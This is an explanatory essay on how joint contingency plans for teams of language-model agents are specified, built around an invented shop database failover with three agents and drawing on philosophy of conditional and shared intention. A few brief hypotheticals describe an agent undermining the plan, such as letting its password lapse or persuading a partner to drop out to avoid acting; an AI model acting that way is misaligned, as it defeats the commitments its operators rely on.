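# Joint contingency plans for teams of AI agents: how they are specified, and why they fail when the event comes

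## What is a joint contingency plan, and what must it state?

A joint contingency plan commits several agents to act together if a named event occurs, each in an assigned role. Organisations have long written such plans for fires, floods and power cuts, with people in the roles. Research on plans for AI agents draws on the philosophy of action, which studies intention, and on work on multi-agent systems. It also draws on distributed computing, where engineers have often had to make separate machines switch over together when one fails.

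In one example, three agents run an online shop. Watcher monitors the main database, Gate controls writes to it (new orders and changes), and Standby keeps a copy. Their plan has a single trigger, which is that the main database does not respond for 30 seconds. Gate then stops writes, Standby takes over as the main database, and Watcher tells the engineer on duty. The engineer may cancel the plan, which otherwise expires at the end of the shift.

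The shop is invented, but many real databases are set up this way. According to *Failover*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used database system PostgreSQL, many installations have a primary server, a standby and a "heartbeat", a regular signal between the two machines that confirms each is still running. PostgreSQL does not supply the software that detects a failure and alerts the standby, so whoever runs the database has to add it and decide what the plan is.

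In the shop, language-model agents do this work. These are programs in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions and calls software tools over many steps. A conventional failover script runs the same commands whenever its condition is met. A language-model agent instead has the plan as text among its other instructions and chooses its next action anew at each step, so the plan may have no effect on what it does.

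### Three rules are not yet a plan

Suppose a developer gives each agent only one line. Gate's line is "if the main database gives no answer for 30 seconds, stop writes". Standby's and Watcher's lines have the same condition, but tell Standby to "take over" and Watcher to "tell the engineer". If the main database loses power, all three conditions are met at about the same moment and the shop recovers.

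If a cable fails between Standby and the main database while every other connection holds, Standby gets no answer for 30 seconds, takes over and announces itself as the new main database. Some of the shop's web servers begin to send it orders. Gate is still getting answers, so it leaves the old path open. All three agents have followed their rules exactly, but two databases now accept writes, and each can sell the last pair of the same shoes. Once someone has repaired the cable, the shop has two conflicting records and no obvious way to merge them.

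Engineers call this condition split brain, and it happens to conventional software too. Google's *Managing Critical State*, a chapter on keeping large services running, describes pairs of file servers in which a server that cannot reach its partner sends a command to shut the partner down, then takes over the files. On a slow network, both servers can reach their time limit and send the command. Because some of these commands get lost, the pair can end up with both servers active or both shut down. In another of Google's cases, a network fault splits a cluster of search servers in two, and each half elects its own leader and keeps accepting writes and deletions. Replacing Standby with a more capable model would not by itself fix the problem, because Standby lacks information about Gate.

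The opposite mismatch is milder. If Gate stops writes and Standby does nothing, the shop takes no orders, but its records stay sound. Agents following separate rules can't favor the milder error, because no rule depends on what another agent has done.

Some computer scientists would still call the three rules a joint plan. *Tensor-Coord* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, defines a joint plan as the collection of the individual plans, so three robots with 20 actions each have a joint plan of 60 action decisions. That definition suits a search for collisions between robots, but it leaves out what each agent may assume about the others, which is the source of the trouble in the shop.

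An older, more demanding usage comes from *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996), which argues that collaborative plans "cannot be recast simply in terms of the plans of individual agents". On this account, a group with such a plan agrees on a recipe, meaning a way of doing the whole action, though the recipe may be incomplete. Each member intends that the whole action be done and that the others succeed in their parts. Some member or subgroup also has a plan for each part, and the shop's three rules supply only these plans for the parts. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) makes the same distinction between drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate by signs and rules of the road, and drivers in a convoy, who are doing something together.

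The developer could add one condition to Standby's rule, so that it takes over only if Gate has confirmed that writes have stopped. The broken cable would then do no harm, and a good plan does roughly this. But the new rule depends on Gate's action, so the developer must also specify what Standby does if Gate never confirms, and who decides when Gate and Standby disagree about the main database. Rules that answer these questions contain most of a joint plan. It is less clear whether the agents need something further, such as Grosz and Kraus's intention that the others succeed. Their specification is for designers, and no experiment supports this particular requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* shows that philosophers still dispute what acting together consists in.

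### What the agents owe and what they know

The repaired rule affects Gate as well as Standby, because Standby now depends on Gate. Researchers on multi-agent systems represent such dependence as a conditional commitment, which is a recorded obligation that one agent (the debtor) owes to another (the creditor) to bring about a result if a condition holds.

In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built this into language-model agents that cooperate in the video game Minecraft. In their running example, one agent hands over planks and its partner makes a crafting table from them. The first agent owes the delivery unconditionally. The partner owes the table only after it has checked its inventory and verified that the planks arrived. The shop can use the same pattern. Once someone has declared the trigger, Gate owes Standby a closed write path, and Standby owes the takeover once Gate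 has confirmed that the path is closed. The Minecraft obligations fall due within the task at hand, but the shop's may go a whole shift without falling due and then lapse.

An agent can also promise to act without setting up the means to do so. *Empty Commitments* (2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, for whether an agent that makes a promise has also made a tool call that would enable it to keep the promise. If Watcher replies "I will alert the engineer" but sets up no recurring check on the database, its promise is empty. The benchmark checks only that an enabling call exists, not that its details match the promise, so Watcher could pass even if it set its check on the wrong database.

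It also matters what each agent knows about the others' knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late. Each student may think she is the only one who knows. When one of them says it aloud, every student learns that the others know too, and that they know she knows.

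If a developer writes the plan into three private sets of instructions, the agents are like the students before anyone has spoken. Standby has its own instruction but no reason to assume that Gate has the matching one. The developer may revise Gate's copy next week and forget Standby's. A single text that all three can read, and can see that the others have read, partly solves this problem. It is harder to say how many levels of "knows that the other knows" a working plan needs. Theorists have developed weaker notions of common knowledge for situations where the strict form seems impossible to get.

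### The parts of the plan

Most of what a plan must contain is familiar from plans for people. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, which Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers how human staff recover government computer systems. It is advice, and it applies to AI agents by analogy, but the gaps it warns of are the ones that appeared in the shop. The table gives a fuller version of the shop's plan, with entries added here for who declares the trigger, the order of actions and a missing member. The ten seconds is an arbitrary figure.

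| Part | Entry in the shop's plan |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The main database gives Watcher no answer for 30 seconds |
| Who declares it | Watcher; the engineer, if Watcher is down |
| Roles | Gate stops writes, Standby takes over, Watcher tells the engineer |
| Order of actions | Watcher alerts Gate and the engineer at once; Standby waits for Gate's confirmation |
| Time limit | Gate has ten seconds to confirm; the plan lapses at the end of the shift unless it is already running |
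| Who may cancel | The engineer on duty |
| Missing member | If Gate does not confirm, Standby remains a copy and Watcher calls the engineer again |

The trigger now names an observer. Before, "no answer for 30 seconds" was ambiguous because each agent has its own connection to the database and can get a different result. But the lack of an answer is still only a symptom, and the shop cares about whether the database has failed. Google's engineers list several problems that can look like a complete break in the network: a very slow network, the loss of only some messages, or a slowdown in one direction. A plan can therefore go into action when nothing has failed, which is a false alarm. NIST suggests other grounds for activating a plan, such as the extent of the damage and whether the outage will probably outlast the time set for recovery. Both require more judgement than a 30-second timer,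 and agents can judge them differently.

This is one reason to name a single declarer. NIST recommends that only one individual have the authority to activate the plan, and that the plan identify a successor. If Watcher is the declarer, Gate and Standby act on its declaration and ignore their own readings. The drawback is that a faulty Watcher can set off the whole plan or keep it from starting, and the successor helps only when Watcher is plainly down.

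Each agent needs to know some things about the others' roles, but not everything. In Grosz and Kraus's example, Kate and Dan cook dinner together. Kate need not know how Dan makes the lasagna, but the two cannot both use one pan at the same time. Similarly, Gate need not know the details of Standby's takeover, but it does need to know that Standby is waiting for its confirmation. NIST likewise recommends that recovery teams understand how their work depends on one another's.

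In this example, safety depends mostly on the order of actions. If Gate acts first, a plan that breaks off halfway leaves the shop closed with one good set of records. Gate also has to keep the old path shut until someone reopens it, because the old main database may restart a few minutes later, still configured as the primary. The PostgreSQL documentation warns that this leads to confusion and eventually data loss unless there is some way to tell the old database that it is no longer the primary.

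The plan specifies time in three places: the 30 seconds in the trigger, a deadline for each step, and an expiry for the whole plan. The deadlines let the other agents know when to stop waiting, and NIST says procedures should include escalation, such as a call to someone more senior, when an action runs late. The expiry needs care because the shift may end during a failure. If the database goes silent ten seconds before the shift ends, the plan expires before the trigger is complete, so the next shift needs its own plan already in force. If the shift ends while Standby is taking over, a simple expiry would release the agents halfway through, which is why the table includes an exception.

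Only the engineer may cancel a commitment, which is called release. Gate may not excuse itself, even when orders are coming in fast. Philosophers disagree about whether a member of a group may ever withdraw alone. If the engineer cancels before Gate has acted, nothing more needs to be done. Cancelling after the takeover cannot restore the earlier state, because the copy has become the main database and the shop has no standby until someone builds a new one. NIST's guide therefore ends with a formal deactivation, which includes tests of the recovered system, a fresh backup and an announcement to everyone concerned. The shop's plan would need to include this step too.

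The entry for a missing member is the easiest to leave out, because the person writing the plan tends to assume that everyone will be available. NIST recommends alternates for team leaders and a procedure for when staff cannot be reached, and it cautions that an email may go unread. The shop's fallback is the engineer, and an example from Google shows the weakness of relying on a human. When a database's primary cannot determine whether its secondary is healthy, it takes itself out of service and alerts a human. No data are lost, but the service is down, and such faults tend to occur during larger breakdowns, when the engineers already have too much to do.

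NIST observes that more detailed plans are usually less versatile. Yet it also wants people who have never seen a plan to be able to follow it without having to assume any steps. A language-model agent that starts a new session with no record of the last one is in much the same position as those people, which is an argument for spelling out the steps.

### Four points of failure

Even a complete plan can fail at four points: writing, noticing, willingness and execution. The writer may set the limit at 30 seconds on a network that often stalls for 40, so the agents swap databases unnecessarily. Watcher may be busy with a sales report when the database stops responding, and send no declaration. Gate may receive the declaration but leave the path open because it also has instructions to keep orders flowing. Or Gate may try to stop writes and fail because its password has expired.

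Activation comes between noticing and execution. It is the point at which an agent concludes that the trigger has occurred and its conditional commitment calls for action. The database alone would not show whether Gate never received the declaration, received it and carried on, or issued a command that failed, because writes continued in all three cases. Zhu and colleagues separately check whether the agents formed a commitment, whether they fulfilled it, and whether fulfilling it accomplished the original task. These checks allow a partial diagnosis, since a commitment fulfilled without accomplishing the task suggests a fault in what the agents agreed to do. To tell whether Gate failed to notice the declaration or was unwilling to act on it, an investigator would also need a record of what reached Gate and what Gate did next.

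## What does an agent commit itself to when it intends something conditionally?

For most of a shift, Standby's part in the plan is only a conditional intention to take over if the main database fails. Philosophers have written little about such intentions. Much of what exists is a debate between Kirk Ludwig and Luca Ferrero, and it concerns human agents.

In *What are Conditional Intentions?*, Ludwig (2015) distinguishes an ordinary intention, which is a commitment to a plan of action, from a conditional intention, which is a commitment to a contingency plan. A contingency plan settles what to do on learning that something relevant has happened. For example, Gate has a plan of action if it intends to close the write path at midnight for maintenance, but a contingency plan if it intends to close the path when Watcher declares a failure. In the second case, Gate may never close the path.

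### A commitment or a forecast

"If the main database fails, I will take over" can mean two things. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, calls a condition internal when it is part of what the agent intends, and external when the agent will form the intention only if the condition holds. His example comes from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, where the Don invites a statue to dinner. On the internal reading, the statue already intends to dine if invited. On the external reading, the statue has no intention to dine yet, but would form one if invited.

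An external statement is therefore a forecast about oneself. If Standby's statement is external, it may well be accurate, but Standby has committed itself to nothing, so it breaks no commitment by letting its copy go stale this afternoon. Gate can rely on Standby now only if the condition is internal. The wording doesn't show which reading is right, though Standby's behavior before any failure may offer some evidence.

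On Ludwig's account, an agent that intends something conditionally is committed from the start to watching for the condition and, if it holds, to forming a second, unconditional intention. The account can look external because the agent acts on this second intention, which it forms on learning that the condition holds.

### Three types of condition

Ludwig classifies conditions by how they bear on the agent's reasons. Ferrero sets out and criticises this scheme in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*. A reason-providing condition gives the agent sufficient reason to act. In the shop, 30 seconds without an answer from the main database is the reason for a takeover. An enabling condition removes an obstacle, of which there are two kinds. A precondition makes the action possible. For example, Gate can stop writes only if its password still works. A qualifying condition makes a possible action reasonable.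 Gate's confirmation is one, because Standby could take over without it, but two databases might then accept orders.

The types differ in what follows when the condition fails. A sufficient reason need not be the only one. Ludwig describes someone who has three reasons to repay a debt, each sufficient, and who would still repay it after losing one or two. So "take over if the main database is silent for 30 seconds" leaves Standby free to take over for another good reason, such as the engineer wanting to replace a disk. A qualifying condition also commits the agent not to act while the condition is unmet. Until Gate confirms, the obstacle remains, and Standby must stay a copy. A failed precondition leaves nothing to commit to, since Gate can't stop writes with an expired password whatever it intends. The word "if" covers all three cases, so a developer who wants an agent to hold back when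 the condition is unmet has to write "only if".

Ferrero would instead draw the main distinction between conditions the agent could have chosen differently and conditions it could not. The first group, which he calls restrictive conditions, includes both reason-providing and qualifying conditions. For example, the shop's developer could have set the limit at 60 seconds, but had no say in whether stopping writes requires a password.

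This difference affects what the agent may do about the condition. In the opera, Masetto plans to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée, and Ferrero sees no inconsistency if Masetto also does his best to prevent the attempt. Watcher may likewise clear a full disk so that the main database doesn't fail. But an agent must not work against a precondition. If Standby deliberately let its own password lapse, it would be abandoning the plan.

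### What the agent does not know yet

Ludwig counts an intention as conditional only while its condition is what he calls open. In *Reply to Ferrero*, a condition is open when the agent has not settled whether it holds, the condition matters to whether the agent should act, the agent can find out in time, and the agent has good reason not to control the outcome even if it could. For example, Standby could perhaps bring the main database down by flooding it with requests, but it has good reason not to.

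The agent must also be able to find out, without too much time or effort, whether the condition has been met, and this affects how a developer words the trigger. Standby may be unable to confirm within 30 seconds that the main database has failed, because a slow network looks the same, but it can check immediately whether Watcher has declared a failure.

Sometimes an agent can't find out in time whether its condition holds and goes ahead anyway, which Ludwig treats as acting on a risk. Suppose Standby has lost its connection to both Gate and the main database. It can't learn whether writes have stopped, so if it takes over, it risks doing so while they continue. The plan's "missing member" entry forbids taking this risk.

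### Has an untriggered plan succeeded?

Logicians use a form of "if C, then A", the material conditional, that is true whenever C is false. If we read a conditional intention this way, an agent fulfils it merely because its condition never holds. A plan for what to do if the main database stops answering would then count as a success even if the database answered throughout the shift.

Ferrero rejects this. He considers a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing if the patient is alive tomorrow. The nurse could "fulfil" this intention by killing the patient. The nurse's professional duties might explain what is wrong with that, so Ferrero relies mainly on a different argument, that carrying out an intention is an achievement. Once the condition can no longer hold, there is nothing left to achieve, and the intention is moot. Suppose Watcher restarted the main database whenever it had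 been silent for 29 seconds. The statement "if the database is silent for 30 seconds, Standby takes over" would be true all night, but Standby would have carried out nothing.

Conditional commands are similar. A guard who is told "if the alarm rings, close the doors" has neither disobeyed nor carried out the order if no alarm rings.

Ludwig calls a conditional intention satisfied if its condition does not hold. He also calls it satisfied if the condition holds and the agent, coming to believe that it holds, forms an unconditional intention and acts on it. Ferrero regards the first case as a limiting one, satisfaction by mootness, and notes that Ludwig too gives priority to carrying the intention out. The two therefore largely agree that an untriggered plan has neither failed nor succeeded in the sense that matters, so a hundred shifts in which the takeover is never triggered do not show that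 it works.

The words "through an unconditional intention" exclude lucky coincidences. Ferrero imagines a man who intends to leave a party if his nemesis arrives. Just as the nemesis walks in, kidnappers carry the man away. He ends up away from the party, as he wanted, but he has not carried out his intention. In the shop, writes might likewise stop because Gate itself has crashed, and a log that records only the end of writes would make this look like a success for Gate.

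False alarms are harder to classify. If the man leaves because he mistakes a stranger for his nemesis, Ferrero says that he has executed his intention in error and has not succeeded. Ludwig's formula, read literally, implies the opposite, because the condition did not hold. To count the mistake as a breach, one has to add a commitment not to act unless the condition holds. This is another reason to write "only if" into the shop's plan. Without it, an unnecessary takeover may be foolish without breaking any rule.

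### What the plan demands before activation

Ferrero thinks that a conditional intention makes demands on an agent from the moment the agent adopts it. He contrasts this with conditional commands, which, on a view he attributes to the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, have no force until their condition holds.

Rachar (2023) takes the same position in *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency*, which is mainly about intentions conditional on a partner's intention. For him, the condition must also actually hold for the intention to be activated, so a false alarm only appears to activate it. Even when the intention isn't activated, the agent is rationally required not to make the action impossible. Standby can't build a copy of the database in the seconds after a failure, so it has to keep one up to date throughout the shift.

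Ferrero derives such duties from three norms that philosophers apply to all intentions. An agent should take the means it believes necessary, which for Standby include copying each new order. It should not intend what it believes impossible, so if Standby knows that its copy is corrupt, it can't rationally go on intending to take over with it. And its intentions should be jointly achievable. Conditional intentions can conflict before anyone knows whether the trigger will occur. In Ferrero's example, a woman intends to go to a party if a friend goes and to stay home otherwise. If she can't find out in time, she has to give up one of the two intentions, because waiting at home for news may make her too late for the party. Standby would face a similar conflict if it also planned to use its disk for a sales report on any night without a failure, because clearing space for the report might destroy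 the copy while a failure could still happen that night.

These norms don't require the agent to prepare as though the trigger were certain. Ludwig gives the example of someone who intends to run for office if the incumbent does not. This person doesn't yet campaign or raise money, but does try to find out what the incumbent will do. *A Conditional Intent to Perform* (Klass, 2009), an article on fraudulent promises, likewise finds that treating a condition as an open question reduces the pressure to take the necessary means. For Ferrero, reasonable preparation depends on how likely the condition is, how much is at stake, how burdensome the preparation would be, and how much the agent dislikes risk. He notes that some plans need no preparation, as when a lottery ticket holder has firmly decided what to do with the jackpot but has nothing to do until the draw. If Watcher has a working number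 for the engineer, its duty to call needs almost no preparation either.

The alternative would be an intention that lies dormant until its condition holds. Ferrero finds it hard to see what use such an intention would be. An agent that had one could fail to preserve a necessary means, and when the condition arrived, we could call the agent imprudent but not irrational. He makes the same complaint about promises that take effect only when the condition holds. Until then, the promisor has no obligation to remain able to perform, so it is unclear what assurance the promise gives. If Standby owed nothing before the outage, Gate would have little reason to count on it.

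### Are almost all intentions conditional?

Ferrero holds that conditional intentions are the normal case. Someone who says "I will go to the theatre" does not mean to go after an earthquake or the death of a partner. He calls the full set of conditions, spoken and unspoken, the deep structure of the intention, and writes it roughly as follows:

> the agent intends, on preconditions P1, P2, …, to (act IF C1, C2, …)

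For Standby, the preconditions include a readable copy and a valid password. The conditions after the IF include Watcher's declaration, Gate's confirmation, and no cancellation by the engineer. The dots leave both lists open, because Ferrero thinks nobody can finish either in advance. People rely on a general proviso that the action be feasible and advisable, and fill in the details when something unusual happens or someone challenges them.

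On this view, an agent who learns that a condition holds keeps it in the intention but takes it as given. Masetto, for example, intends to beat Don Giovanni if the Don attempted a seduction. If he discovers partway through the beating that there was no attempt, he has to stop. Ferrero's explanation is that Masetto had the same conditional intention all along. If he had intended to beat the Don no matter what, the discovery would have made no difference.

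Ludwig agrees that intentions depend on their circumstances, but denies that the circumstances are part of what the agent intends. In one of his counterexamples, a man decides to retire because he has enough money. He retires on the first of the year, not knowing that a financial collapse the night before has wiped out his savings. Surely he retired intentionally, but if having enough money was part of what he intended, he did not do what he intended. In another case, a shopper has forgotten why strawberry gelato is on his list and buys it anyway. He seems to know perfectly well what he intends, even without remembering the reason.

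A third objection concerns control. Someone who intends to have apple pie with ice cream is committed to getting the ice cream. By the same logic, Ludwig argues, someone who intends to go to a party in the circumstance that a certain person attends would have to help bring that person along. In the shop, Standby would then have a reason to cause an outage. Ferrero's 2009 paper answers that a restrictive condition is background to the action and not part of what the agent aims to bring about. The retirement case is harder for his view, which makes success depend on whether the condition really holds.

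Ludwig says that his counterexamples aren't decisive, but Ferrero had already conceded a related problem in his comment on Ludwig's paper. Ludwig had complained that the category of conditional intention "threatens to swallow all intentions", and Ferrero admits that he has become uneasy about how many conditions he includes in an intention's content. He still thinks Ludwig's category is too narrow. Gillessen, in *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention*, also rejects the idea of hidden conditional clauses, arguing that even unconditional intentions license only limited inferences. Klass separates conditions the agent treats as open questions from background conditions it takes as given, a distinction close to Ludwig's.

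Ludwig's category is more useful for contingency planning because it picks out the conditions an agent still has to watch. Ferrero gives the better warning about what can change after the agent thinks it knows the answer. He himself suspects that the two accounts differ little on how conditional intentions operate.

### Applying this to AI agents

The discussion below applies work on human agents to software. The norms describe what a rational person should do, and they don't predict what a language model will do. A developer can still use them as a specification without deciding whether Standby has intentions.

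A person who intends to take over in an emergency can usually work out that they will need a current copy of the database. The developer need not rely on Standby to make this inference, and can write the preparation as a separate duty that applies now, such as "keep the copy no more than five seconds behind the main database". Someone can check whether Standby is meeting that duty without waiting for an emergency, although this does not test the takeover itself.

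If Standby starts a new session during a failure and finds only the note "take over as main database", it can carry out the instruction but can't tell when the reason for it no longer applies. A better note would also record the trigger, who declared it and when, and whether Gate has confirmed.

The developer also has to decide what happens if the main database answers again five seconds after Watcher's declaration. Masetto's case suggests that Standby should go back to waiting. This may be right before the takeover begins, provided that Gate reopens the old path. After the takeover, it is too late for Standby to go back, just as it is too late for the engineer to cancel. The plan therefore needs a stated point after which a recovery of the old database no longer stops the takeover.

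## What makes a conditional plan the group's own?

Standby's takeover depends on an outside event, the failure of the main database, and on the other members, because Watcher has to declare the failure and Gate has to close the write path. One conditional intention can include both kinds of condition, but only the other members' actions can depend on what Standby intends. Gate and Standby, for example, may each be willing to act only if the other does. It is then unclear whether either has committed itself to anything.

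Even if three agents have matching intentions, the group may not have a plan of its own. The agents could be like drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate without forming a convoy.

Rachar compares ordinary traders, whose separate deals happen to produce a market price, with conspirators who make the same deals in order to fix that price. The conspirators watch one another and adjust their trades to keep the price on target. They are also disposed to help a partner in difficulty and have some basis for settling disagreements about how to proceed. These dispositions are likely to matter most when something happens that the text of a contingency plan does not cover.

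Many philosophers explain the difference by saying that each participant is committed to the whole activity as well as to a part of it. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, imagines two people going to Las Vegas by car, only one of whom can drive. If the one who can drive says "we intend to go by car" but refuses to drive, the statement and the refusal conflict, even if nobody assigned the driving. Similarly, if Gate were committed to the whole switch and saw that Watcher could not reach the engineer, it would have a reason to try to do so itself.

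### Fitting individual plans together

Michael Bratman builds a group's intention from ordinary intentions of its members. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, each participant has an intention of the form "I intend that we J", where J is the joint activity. Gate's would be "I intend that we move the shop to the standby database if Watcher declares a failure", which covers more than "I intend to stop writes".

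Two people may each intend that they paint the house together, while one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Bratman therefore also requires each participant to intend that their subplans mesh, meaning that all of them can be carried out together. Subplans that fit only by luck don't meet this requirement, because the participants must be disposed to restore the fit if it breaks down. Suppose Gate plans to stop writes by shutting down a network link that Standby needs to copy the last few orders. If Gate intends that their subplans mesh, it will look for another way to stop writes.

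The norm that an individual's intentions should be consistent also creates the pressure to fit in with others. Each participant intends to act in accordance with the others' plans, and because of them, so a participant who makes a plan that conflicts with a partner's has inconsistent intentions. Explaining this pressure doesn't require a separate group mind. The participants may also have different reasons for taking part, as when legislators from rival parties pass a law together.

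The main objection is that one person's intention seems unable to settle what a group will do. *How To Share An Intention* (Velleman 1997) gave this objection its influential form. To intend something is to settle what to do, and people can settle only what is up to them. But "I intend that we dine together" seems to settle what you will do as well. If my intention really settles what we will do, there is nothing left for yours to settle. If it doesn't, I seem to be intending something I can't settle.

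Bratman answers that a person can intend something they don't fully control if they can reasonably predict the rest. Someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if they can safely predict sunshine. Similarly, I can intend that we paint the house if I can predict that you will have the matching intention. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, argues that relying on such predictions can disrupt the practical reasoning that was supposed to produce the intention. But predicting an action doesn't make it involuntary, so prediction may still be compatible with respect for a partner. The shop also presents a more ordinary difficulty, since Gate may have little basis for a prediction if Standby has never taken over before.

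### A commitment that no member can drop alone

Margaret Gilbert thinks that a group's intention is not made up of its members' personal intentions. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Roth adds that a passer-by might also criticise Jack, but Sue has a special standing to do so because her criticism is part of what the two are doing together.

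Jack's intention does not easily explain this standing. Roth imagines that Jack intends to give $10 to Mark, who wants it, but has neither promised the money nor mentioned it. If Jack changes his mind, he may have let himself down, but Mark has no special ground for complaint, even if Jack intended to give the money because Mark wanted it. In multi-agent systems terms, an intention alone does not create a debtor or a creditor.

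Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that an adequate account of shared intention must meet three criteria. The disjunction criterion says that people can share an intention even if none of them personally intends to contribute. If two walkers agree to climb a hill and each privately loses interest halfway up, they still share the intention to reach the top until one of them speaks. The concurrence criterion says that everyone must agree before a shared intention is changed or cancelled, or a member is released from it. The obligation criterion says that each member owes it to the others to do what the shared intention calls for.

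Gilbert's own account is that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend "as a body" to do something. This explains why no member may withdraw alone. I can undo a personal decision by myself because I made it by myself. A joint commitment comes into force only when everyone has openly expressed readiness for it, and it isn't made up of personal commitments that members could withdraw one by one, so undoing it takes everyone's agreement. Gilbert has also suggested that Sue in a sense owns Jack's keeping pace, which is why she can give up the claim to it and he can't.

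Parties can share an intention without having made an agreement. Gilbert describes a case in which Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. The two exchange pleased glances and start working out the details, and from then on they share an intention. This suggests that agents could make a developer's plan their own, but they would have to adopt it openly together, not just each receive a copy.

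Many philosophers find the ban on withdrawing alone too strict. Roth describes a range of possible rules. At one end, a participant may leave after any change of mind. At the other end is Gilbert's rule, which requires everyone's consent. In between, a participant may revise or leave the plan, but the others may challenge the decision. Roth rejects Gilbert's rule. It would also be awkward in an emergency, because a member whose consent is needed may have crashed. The shop's plan avoids this by giving the engineer the power of release.

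The obligation criterion is also in dispute. Bratman argues that when people raid a village together, the raid is a shared activity, but a raider who slacks off is surely not obliged to loot harder. Gilbert replies that the raider is obliged, though not morally, and that this kind of obligation holds even when one person forced the other to join. Critics also suspect that her account is circular, since openly expressing readiness to one another already seems to be something people do together.

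Gilbert's case rests partly on what people would ordinarily say about walks and hills, and researchers have begun to check whether people do say it. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar asked participants whether someone leaving a joint activity would "have to" request permission, and whether the person "should" notify the partner. *intuitions about joint commitment* relays the criticism that this change in wording may explain part of the difference in the answers, and says it is an open question whether most people share Gilbert's intuitions.

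### "I will if you will"

Velleman's own solution to the problem of settling starts from an ordinary exchange. One person says "I'll go for a walk if you will", and the other answers "Then I will". On his analysis, each speaker intends to walk on condition that the other intends to as well. Neither claims to decide for the other. Once both have spoken, both conditions are met, and the two intentions together settle that both people will walk, which neither person could settle alone.

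This proposal was inspired by Gilbert's early description of people expressing conditional commitments that bind nobody until everyone has expressed one. She later disavowed the idea that conditional intentions make up a shared one. The proposal requires no group minds and no new type of attitude. To Roth, the two walkers sound as if they were negotiating a truce. That may be odd for a walk, but it is reasonable for two machines when a mistake by either could corrupt the shop's records.

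His main objection is that the exchange commits nobody. Suppose first that the conditions are external, so that an agent has no intention until its condition holds. Then:

1. Gate will intend the switch if Standby intends it.
2. Standby will intend the switch if Gate intends it.
3. So Gate will intend the switch if Gate intends it.

The third line is true whatever Gate does, and every line holds whether both agents intend the switch or neither does. Roth compares this to intending to go cycling at noon if one intends at noon to go, which leaves open whether to go. An intention to cycle if it is sunny does settle something, because the weather doesn't depend on what the cyclist intends. The plan's trigger is harmless for the same reason, and only the condition about the other members makes the plan circular.

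If two agents each intend to act on the condition that the other intends to, their intentions permit them both to act but give neither a reason to do so. Roth imagines two people who each intend to shoot the other if the other intends to shoot. Presumably they shouldn't now both form a firm intention to shoot.

The alternative is to make the condition internal to what each agent intends, so that each already has an intention: "I intend (that we switch, if you intend likewise)". The first of Roth's two objections to this version is that the intentions no longer depend on each other in the right way. If Gate drops its intention, Standby still has one, whereas when two people walk together, neither would normally have an intention about the walk unless the other had one too.

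He also argues that the agents can escape too easily. If I intend to give you $1,000 so long as I don't snap my fingers in the next minute, I can live up to that intention either by paying or by snapping my fingers, so it is hard to see the point of forming it. Two walkers, Bob and Sue, are in a similar position. If Bob stops intending to walk, Sue has no reason to keep her intention. But Bob was committed only so long as Sue was, so by dropping out he removes the condition that would have made dropping out a fault.

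Roth argues that a participant in a shared activity can act on a partner's intention, much as a person can act on an earlier decision without deciding again. He thinks this is possible because the partner sometimes has the authority to settle what both will do. He would give up the attempt to explain shared activity in terms of separate wills.

### Does Rachar's reply succeed?

Rachar defends the conditional account and accepts that external conditions fail. He requires each intention to be internal and also reciprocal, so that its condition is the partner's matching intention. The partner's intention determines whether the intention is activated. Standby can have its intention all week, but the intention pushes Standby towards the switch only when Standby learns that Gate has a matching one. For Rachar, this is the dependence that matters between partners, and it is irrelevant whether Gate's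 intention caused Standby's to exist.

To block Bob's escape, he adds that the intention must be non-precautionary. A precautionary intention, like Masetto's, has a condition that the agent doesn't want and is free to prevent. Each participant hopes their partner will take part, so each is also committed to not causing the partner to drop out.

The shop's plan needs both attitudes. It is precautionary about the outage, but Gate must not treat Standby's participation as something to prevent. If Gate avoided closing the write path by persuading Standby to leave the plan, it would satisfy a crude reading of "only if Standby takes part" but defeat the plan's purpose.

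Two agents' conditional intentions can deadlock if each requires the partner to intend the switch outright. Suppose Gate has only a conditional intention, to make the switch if Standby intends it, and Standby has the same conditional intention about Gate. Neither intends the switch outright, so neither condition holds and nothing happens.

Letting each agent require only a conditional intention from the other does not fix the problem. Gate would then intend to make the switch if Standby had the intention "make the switch if Gate intends to." But Standby's intention has changed in the same way, so it no longer matches the simpler one in Gate's condition. Adding another layer to both intentions reproduces the mismatch.

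The arrangement works if only Gate has the extra layer. Standby's simple conditional intention satisfies Gate's condition, which activates Gate's intention, and that satisfies Standby's condition. Rachar sets this solution aside as not reciprocal, because one partner always has one layer fewer. A developer has less reason to reject it, since the shop's plan already gives Gate and Standby different positions in the order of actions, and it makes little difference if their conditions differ too.

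Rachar instead follows Velleman in taking the word "likewise" seriously. Gate's condition is that Standby has an intention of the same form as Gate's. This can't be written out in full, because describing Standby's intention leads back to Gate's. Velleman accepts that the description is incomplete, since two intentions can match in what they leave out as well as in what they spell out, just as a ratio can be fixed when neither of its terms is. He also cites a notice in British books that forbids resale unless the seller imposes a similar condition on the next buyer. Readers understand the notice, although nobody could write out all the conditions it calls for.

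This does break the circle. On the external reading, whether Gate has an intention depends on whether Standby has one, and the reverse. On Rachar's version, the question about existence has its own answer:

> Gate's intention is activated if and only if Standby has a matching intention and Gate knows it.

If both agents have the intention and both know it, both intentions are activated. Doing nothing is no longer an equally good solution.

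Roth objects to the word "likewise" because there must be some content before anyone can ask whether two contents are alike. Roth notes that the philosopher Kit Fine is also sceptical about Velleman's solution. Roth's objection is serious for thoughts in two people's heads but less so for written plans, because a program can compare two copies of a text without working out everything the text implies. Computer scientists have studied programs that base their choices on one another's code.

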